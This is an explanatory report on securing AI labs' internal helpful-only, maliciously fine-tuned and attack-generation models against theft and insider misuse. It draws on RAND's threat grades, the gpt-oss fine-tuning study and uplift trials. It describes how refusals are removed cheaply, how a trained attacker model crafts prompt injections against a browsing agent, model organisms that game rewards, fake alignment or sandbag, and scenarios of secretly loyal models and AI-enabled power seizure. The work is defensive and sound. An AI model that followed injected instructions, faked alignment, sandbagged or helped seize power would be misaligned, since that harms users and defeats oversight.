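# Securing AI labs' internal attack-generation and helpful-only models against theft, leaks and insider misuse

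## Models without safeguards and models built to attack

Companies that develop large AI models keep some versions that they never offer to the public. Some of these comply with requests that the public product refuses, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. Others generate attacks, either text that tricks another AI system into disobeying its user or code that breaks into software. Companies use both kinds to test how much harm a model could do if misused and whether their products' safeguards work. If one of these versions leaks, or an employee uses it for private purposes, the product's safeguards don't help, because the company has removed them or because they exist only on the public service. The only remaining protection is the company's own security, which determines who can access the model and how hard it is to steal a copy.

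### The layers of protection on a released model

A trained language model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own hardware or train it further, which changes the weights. Most users have only inference access, meaning they send prompts to the company's servers and read the answers.

The innermost safeguard is built into the model's weights. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer gives it refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. A developer can also remove some of the dangerous material from the text beforehand. OpenAI did both with gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it published in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company filtered out hazardous biosecurity material and cut several biology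 datasets by about half. The cut made little measurable difference, since o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the uncut data, did about as well as gpt-oss on biology questions once the researchers had removed its refusals.

The next layer consists of classifiers, programs that run on the company's servers, outside the main model. They scan for signs of misuse and can block an exchange or flag it for review. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking skill that the company gave only to selected partners, divides what its classifiers look for into three bands. The first is prohibited use, such as writing computer worms. The second is high-risk work that has some legitimate purposes, such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). The third is everyday security work, such as looking for flaws.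 The classifiers monitored the vetted partners' exchanges but did not block them. In models for general release, Anthropic planned to block the first band and, in many or most cases, the second. The company can also check who a customer is, watch an account for patterns of abuse and withdraw access.

Stolen weights come with very little of the protection built around a model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are "the same underlying model". Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for Mythos. Someone who stole Fable's weights would therefore also have Mythos's weights.

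### The internal variants

A helpful-only model follows instructions but lacks the training that would make it refuse harmful ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, describes tests on many snapshots, which are full copies of the weights from different points in training. Several had gone through broad safety training, and several others were helpful-only, with the harmlessness training taken out. The Mythos Preview card, published two months later, also mentions a helpful-only version from the training period, without any safeguards. A single training run can therefore leave a company with several helpful-only copies to protect.

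A company with the right equipment can make a helpful-only model without much difficulty. Wallace and colleagues did so by adding a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and a scoring rule rewards the desired ones. They rewarded answers that complied with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and with mild tuning the model kept its ability on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions.

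A maliciously fine-tuned model has lost its refusals and gained dangerous skills. The same team made two from gpt-oss to simulate an adversary with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. For biology, they trained the model on specialist data and taught it to use a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden string. The biology version beat o3, an earlier OpenAI model, by one point on one of the company's own tests and trailed it on the others. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached "High" capability, which in biology means meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat. OpenAI kept both versions in-house. This reassuring result applies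 only to gpt-oss, and a lab that repeats the exercise today starts from a much stronger model. Mythos Preview, for example, could already find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own.

Attack-generation models have a longer history. In 2022, testers mostly wrote trick questions for chatbots by hand, which was slow and expensive. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a second language model to write the questions, with methods ranging from plain prompting to reinforcement learning. They put the questions to a chatbot with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and used a classifier to pick out offensive replies, finding tens of thousands.

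Attacker models from 2025 and 2026 target more serious failures than offensive replies. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one that the company trained against its own web-browsing agent. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in a web page or an email, which the agent mistakes for an order from its user. The attacker model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the browsing agent would reason and act. The attacker revises and retests its draft several times before committing to a final version, and reinforcement learning rewards the attacks that succeed. The record gives the attacker information that no outside attacker has, because OpenAI does not show the agent's full reasoning to outsiders. The attacker model found attacks that unfold over tens or even hundreds of steps, some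 of them using strategies that the company's human testers had missed. In one attack, an email planted in a user's inbox led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

A model can generate attacks without being specially trained to. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview tools and minimal human steering, and the model found flaws and, in many cases, wrote working exploits for them.

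In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber, a permissive variant for outside security specialists. In OpenAI's example, ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses a request for an exploit of a published flaw. For customers OpenAI has vetted, it writes the exploit but won't try it on a live website, while GPT-5.5-Cyber will. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, not much more skilled, and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. To offset the added permissiveness, OpenAI set stricter account checks, including stronger verification and phishing-resistant logins. Someone who stole the weights could use the permissive model without passing those checks.

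Researchers also deliberately train models to misbehave. They call these model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives examples such as models that cheat to earn their training reward, pretend to share their developer's aims, or deliberately do badly on tests. Companies disclose less about these models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies on the company's "experience with adversarially-designed training processes" for one step of its argument, which probably refers to such work. The more likely harm is that someone inside a company uses such a model where colleagues trust it, since a criminal would have little use for a model that deliberately underperforms.

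A company can also use a reduced-safeguard configuration, which is an ordinary model run with its outer protections off and its weights unchanged. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports cybersecurity results with and without safeguards. The model performed about as well as its predecessor, Opus 4.7, with safeguards on, but was somewhat more capable on most of the tests with them off.

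### Why labs keep them

A model's refusals make it harder to measure what the model can do. The Opus 4.8 result is a mild example, and gpt-oss is a stark one. On a test of long written answers about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it declined to answer. After the team's malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the human experts. The first score was therefore a very poor measure of the model's knowledge, and an outsider with the weights could have closed most of the gap between the two scores by removing the refusals.

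Testing a model without refusals can also reveal limits in its ability to do harm that a refusal would hide. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign, the finished model refused. According to the model's system card, the helpful-only version took part but remained well below the capability needed to run such an operation without people.

Anthropic therefore counts the helpful-only versions in its official results. For the automated biology and chemistry tests of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, it reports the highest score any snapshot achieved. Trials with human participants take longer, so the company ran them on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot, after checking that its scores on the automated tests were comparable.

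A lab could try to manage without a helpful-only model. Wallace and colleagues had no helpful-only versions of their competitors' models, so they got around refusals with jailbreaks (prompts that defeat refusal training) and by sampling answers repeatedly. But the score then depends partly on the testers' skill at jailbreaking, and a low score may only reflect a lack of that skill. The team did have a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3, which they used as an upper estimate of what a skilled jailbreaker could get out of the public version.

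Labs also need strong attack models because a safeguard that stops weak attacks may still fail against a strong one, and developers want to find such failures before real attackers do. OpenAI trains its most advanced models as attackers so that the attacks improve as the models do. It then trains Atlas's browsing agent on the attacks that succeed, and by December 2025 it had released one agent hardened this way to all Atlas users. An attack model that is better at finding successful attacks would also be more dangerous if it were stolen or leaked.

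The simplest precaution would be to delete these models after testing, but the Opus 4.6 card suggests that labs keep them because they can help test later models. Anthropic audited Opus 4.6's behavior by having a helpful-only version of Opus 4.5, the previous generation, hold test conversations with it and grade them. The audit used about 2,400 conversations for each model in the comparison. An auditor that refused to play a malicious user would presumably have been much less useful.

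### What there is to lose

"Losing" a model can mean four different things, and the damage differs in each.

An attacker gains the most by obtaining the weights. The company cannot take the copy back, and the attacker can run the model for as long as they can pay for the hardware, with no classifier to block requests and no account for the company to close. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that adversaries with the weights can train away any remaining safety measures, automate their own AI research, or misuse the model on a large scale.

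Which version a thief takes matters less than it may seem, because the refusal training in ordinary weights can be removed. Wallace and colleagues did this with one extra stage of training. They used OpenAI's own training system, which few thieves would have, but earlier researchers had removed refusals from other open models with simpler methods. Stealing the helpful-only version therefore saves a skilled group a step, while for an unskilled group it removes the last obstacle. A maliciously fine-tuned version saves more, since someone has already gathered the specialist data and paid for the computing. How many attackers belong in each group is a question for threat analysis. RAND, an American research organization, grades attackers from amateurs to the most capable states.

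With inference access, the version of the model matters a great deal. A person with an ordinary account faces refusals, classifiers and monitoring. A helpful-only model does not refuse, and if the company has also turned off the classifiers for a test, only its logs are left. Delaney and colleagues judge that helpful-only variants inside companies substantially increase the potential for misuse. The company has more control over inference access than over stolen weights. It can cut off the access, can read the prompts if it keeps them, and does not have to let the user retrain the model. But an employee who wants a few dangerous answers does not need to smuggle out an enormous file, and can keep the answers after the access ends.

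Stored outputs are records left by testing, most importantly collections of attacks that work. Companies have not always kept these secret. Anthropic published 38,961 attacks on its own models with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) so that others could study them. The harmful replies in that set ranged from offensive language to subtler unethical advice. A collection today may include prompt injections that make a browsing agent send money or email, or exploits for unpatched flaws. Anyone who obtains it can use the attacks without the model or skill that produced them. OpenAI's attacker model also receives the target's private reasoning, and if the company stores that reasoning, a thief could see how the agent was fooled. Because these collections are mostly text and code, they are small and easier to steal than model weights.

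A record of an attack or software flaw also loses much of its value once OpenAI has trained its agent against the attack or the software maker has fixed the flaw, so the worst time for a leak is between discovery and repair. Transcripts from biology tests do not lose value this way, because no software update stops a laboratory procedure from working. The procedures may be wrong, however. In Anthropic's trial with a helpful-only Mythos Preview, no participant produced a complete procedure.

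The training recipe is the data, scoring rule and settings that turn an ordinary model into a helpful-only, maliciously fine-tuned or attacking one. Someone who obtains it still needs a model to apply it to and the computing power to do so, and to copy OpenAI's browser attacker they would also need a target whose reasoning they can read. But a recipe can be reused on a stolen model, on one that anyone can download, and quite possibly on a stronger one released next year. Wallace and colleagues weighed this when they published, so they described their method only at a high level and withheld the weights. The data may be the part most worth guarding, since by their account assembling some of it took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes, for much this reason, that companies extend their inventories of internal models to cover training data and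 proprietary algorithms. However, part of any recipe is know-how, which employees take with them when they change jobs.

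## Threat analyses: who could steal or misuse such a model

The grades of attacker mentioned above come from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which examines how someone could steal a large model's weights and what it would take to stop them. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government security specialists, but only two of the 32 specialized in insider threats. The study covers the theft, copying and imitation of weights but not misuse by people who already have permission to prompt a model, so its list of attacks does not include an employee asking a helpful-only model for something dangerous.

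### Five grades of attacker

RAND grades an operation by how many people it has, how long they work, how much they can spend and what they start with. It calls these grades operational capacities.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure | Professional hackers working alone |
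| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | Crime syndicates, industrial spies; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100 specialists in hacking, spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as intercepting communications | Many state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

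Attackers in each grade can do everything those in lower grades can. RAND estimates that the top states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

Insiders are hard to place on this scale. A lone employee has much less money and expertise than a crime syndicate, but RAND puts both in OC3 because the employee already has access that the syndicate would have to gain, and because defending well against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. This grouping obscures an important threat, which is that a state could recruit an employee and combine the resources of OC4 or OC5 with an insider's access.

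### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND drew on published work and experts to list possible attack vectors, meaning distinct methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights. It kept a vector if it found a real attack on a computer system that had used the method, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely to work, or if several experts testified that secret cases exist. Outsiders cannot check the testimony about secret cases, but RAND relied on it only for a few advanced methods that some states use.

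The 38 vectors fall into nine categories. Only one, human intelligence (spying through people), by definition requires the cooperation of someone at the company. It covers bribing, persuading or extorting an employee, getting a trained agent hired, gaining leverage over the company as an investor or partner, and obtaining access with the consent of some or all of its leaders.

Four other categories of attack often rely on people who mean no harm. Compromising credentials includes tricking an employee into giving up a password. Bypassing the main security system includes finding a spare copy of the weights that someone stored carelessly. Unauthorized physical access includes leaving an infected USB stick where an employee will plug it in. Supply chain attacks include breaking into a vendor that holds the company's data.

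An outsider can usually carry out attacks in the remaining four categories alone. The attacker may run unauthorized code on the company's machines, undermine the access control system (for example, through a weakness in its encryption), or reach data and networks by unusual means such as wiretaps. The fourth category, AI-specific attacks, includes exploiting flaws in machine-learning software and trying to reconstruct the weights from a model's answers. RAND does not sort its categories by dependence on insiders, but its experts agreed that insider threats are present in many of them and deserve significant effort.

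A training recipe can leak in more ways than model weights can, since an employee can explain its main idea in conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) ext ​ends RAND's analysis to the techniques and know-how behind AI models, drawing on a workshop of 20 experts. It keeps RAND's five grades of attacker and lists 44 attack vectors, six of them new. The new ones include former employees and elicitation, in which someone coaxes information out of an employee in conversation. The experts ranked human intelligence gathering as the most serious threat. They judged several routes, including former employees, to be feasible even for an OC1 amateur, because success depends more on the company's lapses than on the attacker's skill. The company's own AI tools can also leak recipes. For example, a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may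 show a restricted technique to someone not authorized to see it.

### How RAND judged feasibility

For every vector and every grade of attacker, RAND estimated the chance that a single operation would succeed against a single target. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20 to 40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. Experts gave initial estimates, commented on RAND's tentative scores and then argued about them in workshops. These are some of the scores that bear on internal models:

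| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Using exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding extra, less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Going through a vendor with access | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
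| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Access approved by company leaders | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Reconstructing weights from answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

RAND scored attacks against an average technology company with only basic protection, so a well-defended lab should do better than the scores suggest. It counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several obstacles remained. Each score describes the most capable attacker in the grade, so the OC3 column doesn't show whether RAND had a crime syndicate or an employee in mind.

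The scores are useful for ranking threats. An amateur has roughly even odds of making some progress with an exposed password but little chance of placing an agent. By the published scores, nine attack vectors are feasible for at least some states but not for OC1 to OC3, although RAND's text counts eight. A company that has prepared only for criminals may never have considered these vectors.

The scores are expert judgments, and nobody has measured the underlying rates. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND describes the results as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. Opinions were fairly close on ordinary hacking but varied widely on human intelligence, physical access and supply chains. They also varied more on states than on less capable attackers. The scores are therefore least reliable for spies and recruited employees, the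 people a lab with helpful-only models has most reason to fear. Views on reconstructing weights from a model's answers ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. RAND also thinks its scores may be too low overall, because most state attacks known to its national security experts never became public.

Turning the scores into a yearly risk of theft would also require knowing how many attackers will try. RAND would give its lowest score to an attack with a 10% chance of success, but ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Multiplying the scores for a chain of steps would not work either, because each score already accounts for the attacker's ability to carry out the earlier steps.

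RAND's 2024 scores are also out of date. RAND marked seven attack vectors as liable to change very rapidly, including social engineering and all the AI-specific attacks. It did not include finding unknown software flaws, for which it gave amateurs the lowest score. That score is probably too low now for an amateur with access to a model like Mythos Preview. One way to get such access is through a stolen or misused attack-generation model.

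### What an internal model adds to insider risk

RAND's grades concern theft of the model. Delaney and colleagues point out that an employee who turns against the company or the public can use the model without stealing it, and do far more damage than they could alone. The employee can also tamper with the model, for instance by corrupting the data that will train its successor.

Delaney and colleagues judge whether this risk is acceptable by asking about means, motive and opportunity. Harm requires all three, so a company could argue that it is safe because one is missing. They recommend making the case on all three, so that the argument still holds if new evidence undermines one of them.

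An insider's means are their own skills plus whatever the model adds. That addition should be measured against models the public can already use, since an employee gains little from an internal model that is no more helpful than a public one. Helpful-only models usually add the most, because the public version would refuse. Internal models also add more before a release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, and during such a period employees have access to abilities that nobody outside has. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments that insiders lack the means to be the first to weaken as models improve.

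Evidence about motive includes background checks, records of security violations and the number of staff the company has flagged as concerns. This is indirect at best, and a trained foreign agent will try to have a clean record. Opportunity is easier to examine. A company can count the people at each level of access, including those who can use versions with reduced safeguards, and check whether it logs everything they do. It can also hire testers to play a malicious insider, ideally one backed by a foreign intelligence service. Arguments from opportunity are strongest when a company repeats these tests regularly, because controls fail in ways their designers did not foresee.

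Delaney and colleagues mostly exclude outside hackers because they think stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing a public one and may be harder. That seems right for a company's main copy of the weights, but it is less obvious for the snapshots and test versions that researchers accumulate, which could easily become the extra, less secure copies on RAND's list.

Their framework describes what companies should report but doesn't estimate how often insiders misuse their access. They want companies to send the insider part to regulators in a confidential annex, since details of vetting and monitoring would help a malicious employee. This means outsiders will see little of the evidence.

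### Careless, recruited and ideological insiders

Many insider incidents involve no malice. RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to mistakes and poor security habits, which it classifies under stolen credentials and misconfigured systems rather than human intelligence. At an AI lab, a researcher might copy a helpful-only snapshot to a convenient server for a test and forget about it. Screening for disloyalty won't find this person, but a system that blocks or reports such copies would help.

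A recruited insider may not know who recruited them. RAND stresses that a spy doesn't have to admit to working for a foreign state and can pose as a business partner, an academic or an activist. The first request can look legitimate, such as paid work trying out a new product. Coercion can also begin with a request that seems harmless. The recruiter persuades an employee to copy one unimportant file, then says it was a serious breach and threatens to report it unless the employee continues. A confidential way to report the approach without losing their job gives an employee who wants to stop a chance to do so. Threats against the employee or their family are cruder, and even minor criminals can make them.

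Some insiders act out of ideological conviction. RAND's example is Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade after Cuba recruited her through her opposition to American policy in Central America. RAND describes how a recruiter could similarly exploit the strong views that AI company employees hold about the technology. The recruiter would appeal to transparency with an employee who thinks the company should be more open, and describe a plan to slow AI down to one who thinks it is advancing too fast. An ideological employee may also act without being recruited. Checks for debts or unexplained income would miss such employees because they are not motivated by money, and they may believe that publishing the weights is a public service. Acting on that belief would be especially dangerous with a maliciously fine-tuned model, and nobody could recall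 the copies.

Companies can't always tell in advance which group a person belongs to, and people can move from one group to another. For example, an extortionist can use an employee's careless mistake to coerce them, and an employee with a grievance can come to act for a cause.

### When the insider runs the company

Senior insiders may be able to exempt themselves from the controls or order someone to switch them off. RAND's "access approved by company leaders" vector covers an outsider who obtains the leaders' consent, often in secret, but leaders could also act on their own behalf.

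In 2025 the research organization Forethought described an extreme version of this danger, in which a small group, or even one person, uses advanced AI to seize power over a country. It considered leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely culprits. It argued that even dictators depend on other people, including soldiers who can refuse to fire, officials who can refuse to sign and engineers who can go to the press. If AI systems replace those people and obey one person, that check disappears.

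Forethought described three ways a leader or small group could use AI to seize power. A leader could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. A leader could also train models to hide a secret loyalty and pass it on to the systems they help build, some of which would eventually be used by the armed forces. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for strategy, hacking or weapons design. A model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful orders matters most in the last case, because that training is one of the few obstacles a plotter with exclusive access would still face.

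The argument rests on many assumptions. It assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and its most direct route to a coup also requires armed forces that rely on autonomous weapons. The supporting evidence is indirect. Small forces have carried out successful coups when they could keep other forces from intervening, and researchers have built models that conceal their goals until a trigger appears, but this doesn't show that a company leader could use such models to stage a coup.

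Critics also argue that a leader strong enough to attempt a coup might first remove the safeguards against one. Forethought accepts this for many safeguards but argues that no single person could remove government oversight or technically enforced terms of use. More cynical critics worry that politicians would use the threat as an excuse to put their own allies in charge of AI labs. Some critics also object to prioritizing human coups, because they think that an AI system seizing power for itself would be much worse, and that a human takeover might even prevent an AI takeover by ending the race to build stronger AI. Defenders reply that a plotter would have to trust the AI and remove the people who could supervise it, which would make it easier for the AI to take power for itself.

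A lab could reduce the danger by training its everyday internal models to resist improper orders and making a helpful-only version only when a particular test needs one. Anyone plotting to misuse that version would then have less time to do so, but the lab would no longer have one readily available to audit later models.

The worry also applies to misuse short of a coup. If the people who review the logs report to an executive who can tell them to stop, the logs don't constrain that executive. Similarly, a rule that requires two people's approval helps only if the second person can safely refuse.

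### Three scenarios

Suppose first that a state, operating at OC4 or OC5, wants a lab's helpful-only weights. RAND's scores suggest that it would probably get into the company's network through an unknown software flaw, a bribed engineer or a stolen password. Getting the weights out is likely to be the hardest step. RAND assumed that the weights of leading models take up terabytes, so copying them is slower and more conspicuous than copying a document. A careful attacker would look for a way around this, such as a spare copy on a less protected system or an employee who can carry out a drive.

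People watching the company's network during the transfer are the most likely to notice a state stealing the model. Afterward there may be nothing to notice, because the state runs its copy on its own machines. RAND reports that most such state-backed intruders go undetected for years. The useful controls therefore act before or during the copying, and monitoring prompts does not stop the theft. The company can keep fewer copies, let staff use the model through an interface that never exposes the file, and set an egress limit so low that the theft would take months. It needs to protect the ordinary model's weights in the same way, since a state could probably remove the refusals itself. If the state is the company's own government and is willing to use its legal powers or force, RAND expects the weights to be much harder to protect than RAND's scores imply.

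An employee on a testing team could use a helpful-only model to attack a former business partner's computers. RAND's categories place this person in OC3 because of their access, but they may have no more hacking skill than an amateur. The asset they misuse is inference access, which they already have, and the model will not refuse their requests. The exploit they take away may be a few pages of code, which an egress limit designed to stop terabytes would not block.

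This employee mainly needs to look normal, which may not be very hard because colleagues on the same team ask for exploits all day as part of their job. A classifier that flags dangerous requests would therefore flag everyone on the team. A reviewer would need to know which system each test was supposed to target to have a chance of spotting a request that fits no approved project. Otherwise the first person to notice may be the victim, who has no reason to suspect an AI company. The controls that matter are a short list of authorized users, logs that identify the individual, a stated purpose for each session and a reviewer from outside the team. Running the model on a network without internet access also helps, since the employee then has to carry the exploit out and launch it elsewhere. Vetting might reveal a grudge, but probably not one that began after hiring.

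In the last case, a well-meaning outside contractor who helps test a lab's attack-generation model reuses a password that has already leaked from another website. The attacker could be an OC1 or OC2 criminal who tries leaked passwords in bulk and doesn't know at first what the account gives access to. RAND gives even an amateur a 40 to 60% chance of making progress with exposed credentials at a company with basic protection. A company that requires a physical security key at login should fare much better.

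Once inside, the criminal has inference access to the model and perhaps to a stored collection of successful attacks. The hardest step may be recognizing what they have found. A criminal who does will probably take the collection first, since it is small and will still be useful after the lab closes the account. The lab's login system has the best chance of detecting the intrusion, for example when the account connects from a new country, but only if the lab monitors contractors as closely as employees. The contractor's firm may not detect the intrusion if the criminal never uses its machines.

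The lab would have been better protected if it had required the security key, set the account to expire when the contract ended and kept the attack collection out of the contractor's reach. Background checks and an egress limit on weights would not have prevented this breach. Afterward, the lab would also need to know which attacks the intruder had copied, so that it could fix the affected products first.

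## Experiments: what a thief or insider would gain

Guarding a helpful-only model more closely than an ordinary one makes sense only if losing it would do more damage. One objection is that it would not, because anyone who steals an ordinary model's weights can train the refusals away. This objection depends on retraining being cheap, which researchers have tested repeatedly, and on the attacker having the weights and knowing how to retrain them.

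### The cost of removing refusals

The claim about cost has held up since 2023. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews the early results. Qi and colleagues found that further training on a few adversarial examples weakened a model's safety training, and that even harmless training data could do so. Yang and colleagues needed roughly a hundred examples to get this effect. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, a 70-billion-parameter model whose weights Meta had published, for under $200 of computing. Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections without access to its weights, using the service that let customers train their own versions.

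Some researchers inside a lab can presumably start training runs on models whose weight files they cannot copy. Given Zhan's result, a researcher with this access could make a private helpful-only version even if the company had blocked access to the official one.

The $200 figure is for Llama 2-Chat, which is now old and small. At the usual two bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 140 gigabytes, while RAND assumed that the weights of leading models take up terabytes. Retraining a model that large would cost a thief more, and just running it would take a lot of hardware. But the thief would have to pay for that hardware whichever version they stole.

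Stripping out refusals could also damage the model, which would make the official helpful-only version worth more. The evidence so far suggests the damage is small. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compares fine-tuning (further training on new examples) with a direct edit to the weights that needs no training. The edit took less computing and better preserved the quality of the model's answers to harmless open-ended questions. Wallace and colleagues also saw little loss when they removed refusals from gpt-oss. A company's own helpful-only version has flaws too. Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, and it thinks some of the model's errors of scientific judgment may be more pronounced in that version.

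Refusals are easy to remove because safety training leaves most of the model's knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, and that a little more training can restore a hidden ability.

If a developer could delete a dangerous ability from a model, a thief who removed the model's refusals would gain little. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (November 2026) tests methods for doing this. A method had to work on a finished model after a test had flagged a danger, withstand an attacker who retrains or edits the weights, and leave neighboring skills intact. None of the methods tested met all three requirements. The experiments used harmless stand-ins (factual recall and running code), so extending the result to dangerous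 biology is an inference, though a reasonable one. The researchers also point out that changing the weights can make recovery harder but not impossible, because an attacker with enough computing power could train a model from scratch.

O'Brien and colleagues favor filtering dangerous material out of a model's pretraining data, which they present as a tamper-resistant safeguard. OpenAI's milder filtering for gpt-oss had little measurable effect. A lab that wants to sell advanced biology help to vetted customers also has a reason not to filter thoroughly. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos share the same weights, so Fable's weights contain every capability that Mythos offers an approved biologist.

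### What malicious training added to gpt-oss

Removing refusals gives a thief access only to capabilities the model already has. Wallace and colleagues also tried to measure how much more a determined group could gain by training the model for harm. They assumed an adversary who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do substantial further training on one, which is roughly the position of a well-funded thief.

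They worked with the larger of the two gpt-oss models. In biology, they compared the result with a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, ran four further tests but left out Kimi K2 and Qwen3 because they came out too late. For hacking, they compared the result only with the ordinary o3, which refused 0.7% of the time.

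| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge that is hard to look up | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |
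| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with web browsing |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated computer networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and giving the model a web browser. Extra training data aimed at the model's weakest skill, finding errors in protocols, did not bring it up to the level of human experts. Taking the most common answer to each question from several copies of the model did not help either.

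The team trained the hacking version on 264 challenges, but its score on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error. The original gpt-oss had never refused a hacking task in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing produced something useful only 4% of the time. The other methods the team tried added no more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts would have helped more. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts is practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably alert the defenders of a live system.

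For gpt-oss, the model's existing ability largely limited how well it could hack, and a seven-figure budget did not raise that limit much. This is mildly reassuring about maliciously fine-tuned versions, but not about the theft of a stronger model. Most of the hacking failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time, using tools badly or abandoning a promising approach too early. Developers work hard to fix these weaknesses for commercial reasons, and a thief who took a model as strong as Mythos Preview might need no malicious training.

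The model's maximum capability for harm may also have been higher than the team measured. They used basic tools and a small training set with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and they did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The comparison with other open models probably understates what those models can do, because the team did not fine-tune them for harm. That comparison mattered for OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss, since people could already download models nearly as good, but it matters less for theft, because a thief would be unlikely to steal a closed model that was no better than a free one.

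### Trials with helpful-only models

Uplift trials compare people's work on a task with and without the model. They measure what a person could do with the model's help, which test scores don't show. Such trials used to be rare. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator: Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven large developers, Anthropic, with running one. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards.

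Anthropic ran a more demanding trial for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. It asked biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or defense, to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a difficult virus already described in print. Each had 16 working hours. Graders checked the protocols for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures |
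|---|---|---|
| Biologists with helpful-only Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Helpful-only Mythos Preview working as an agent | 5 runs | 4.0 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial | 10 | 5.6 |

Six other biologists, who had only the internet, did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group. Still, nobody produced a protocol that would have worked. The best protocols written with Mythos Preview and with Opus 4.6 each had two critical failures. Anthropic had said in advance that it would treat an average below 1.8 critical failures as notable, and the Mythos Preview group's average was well above that. Someone with a perfect protocol would still have to do the laboratory work, which is hard for experts.

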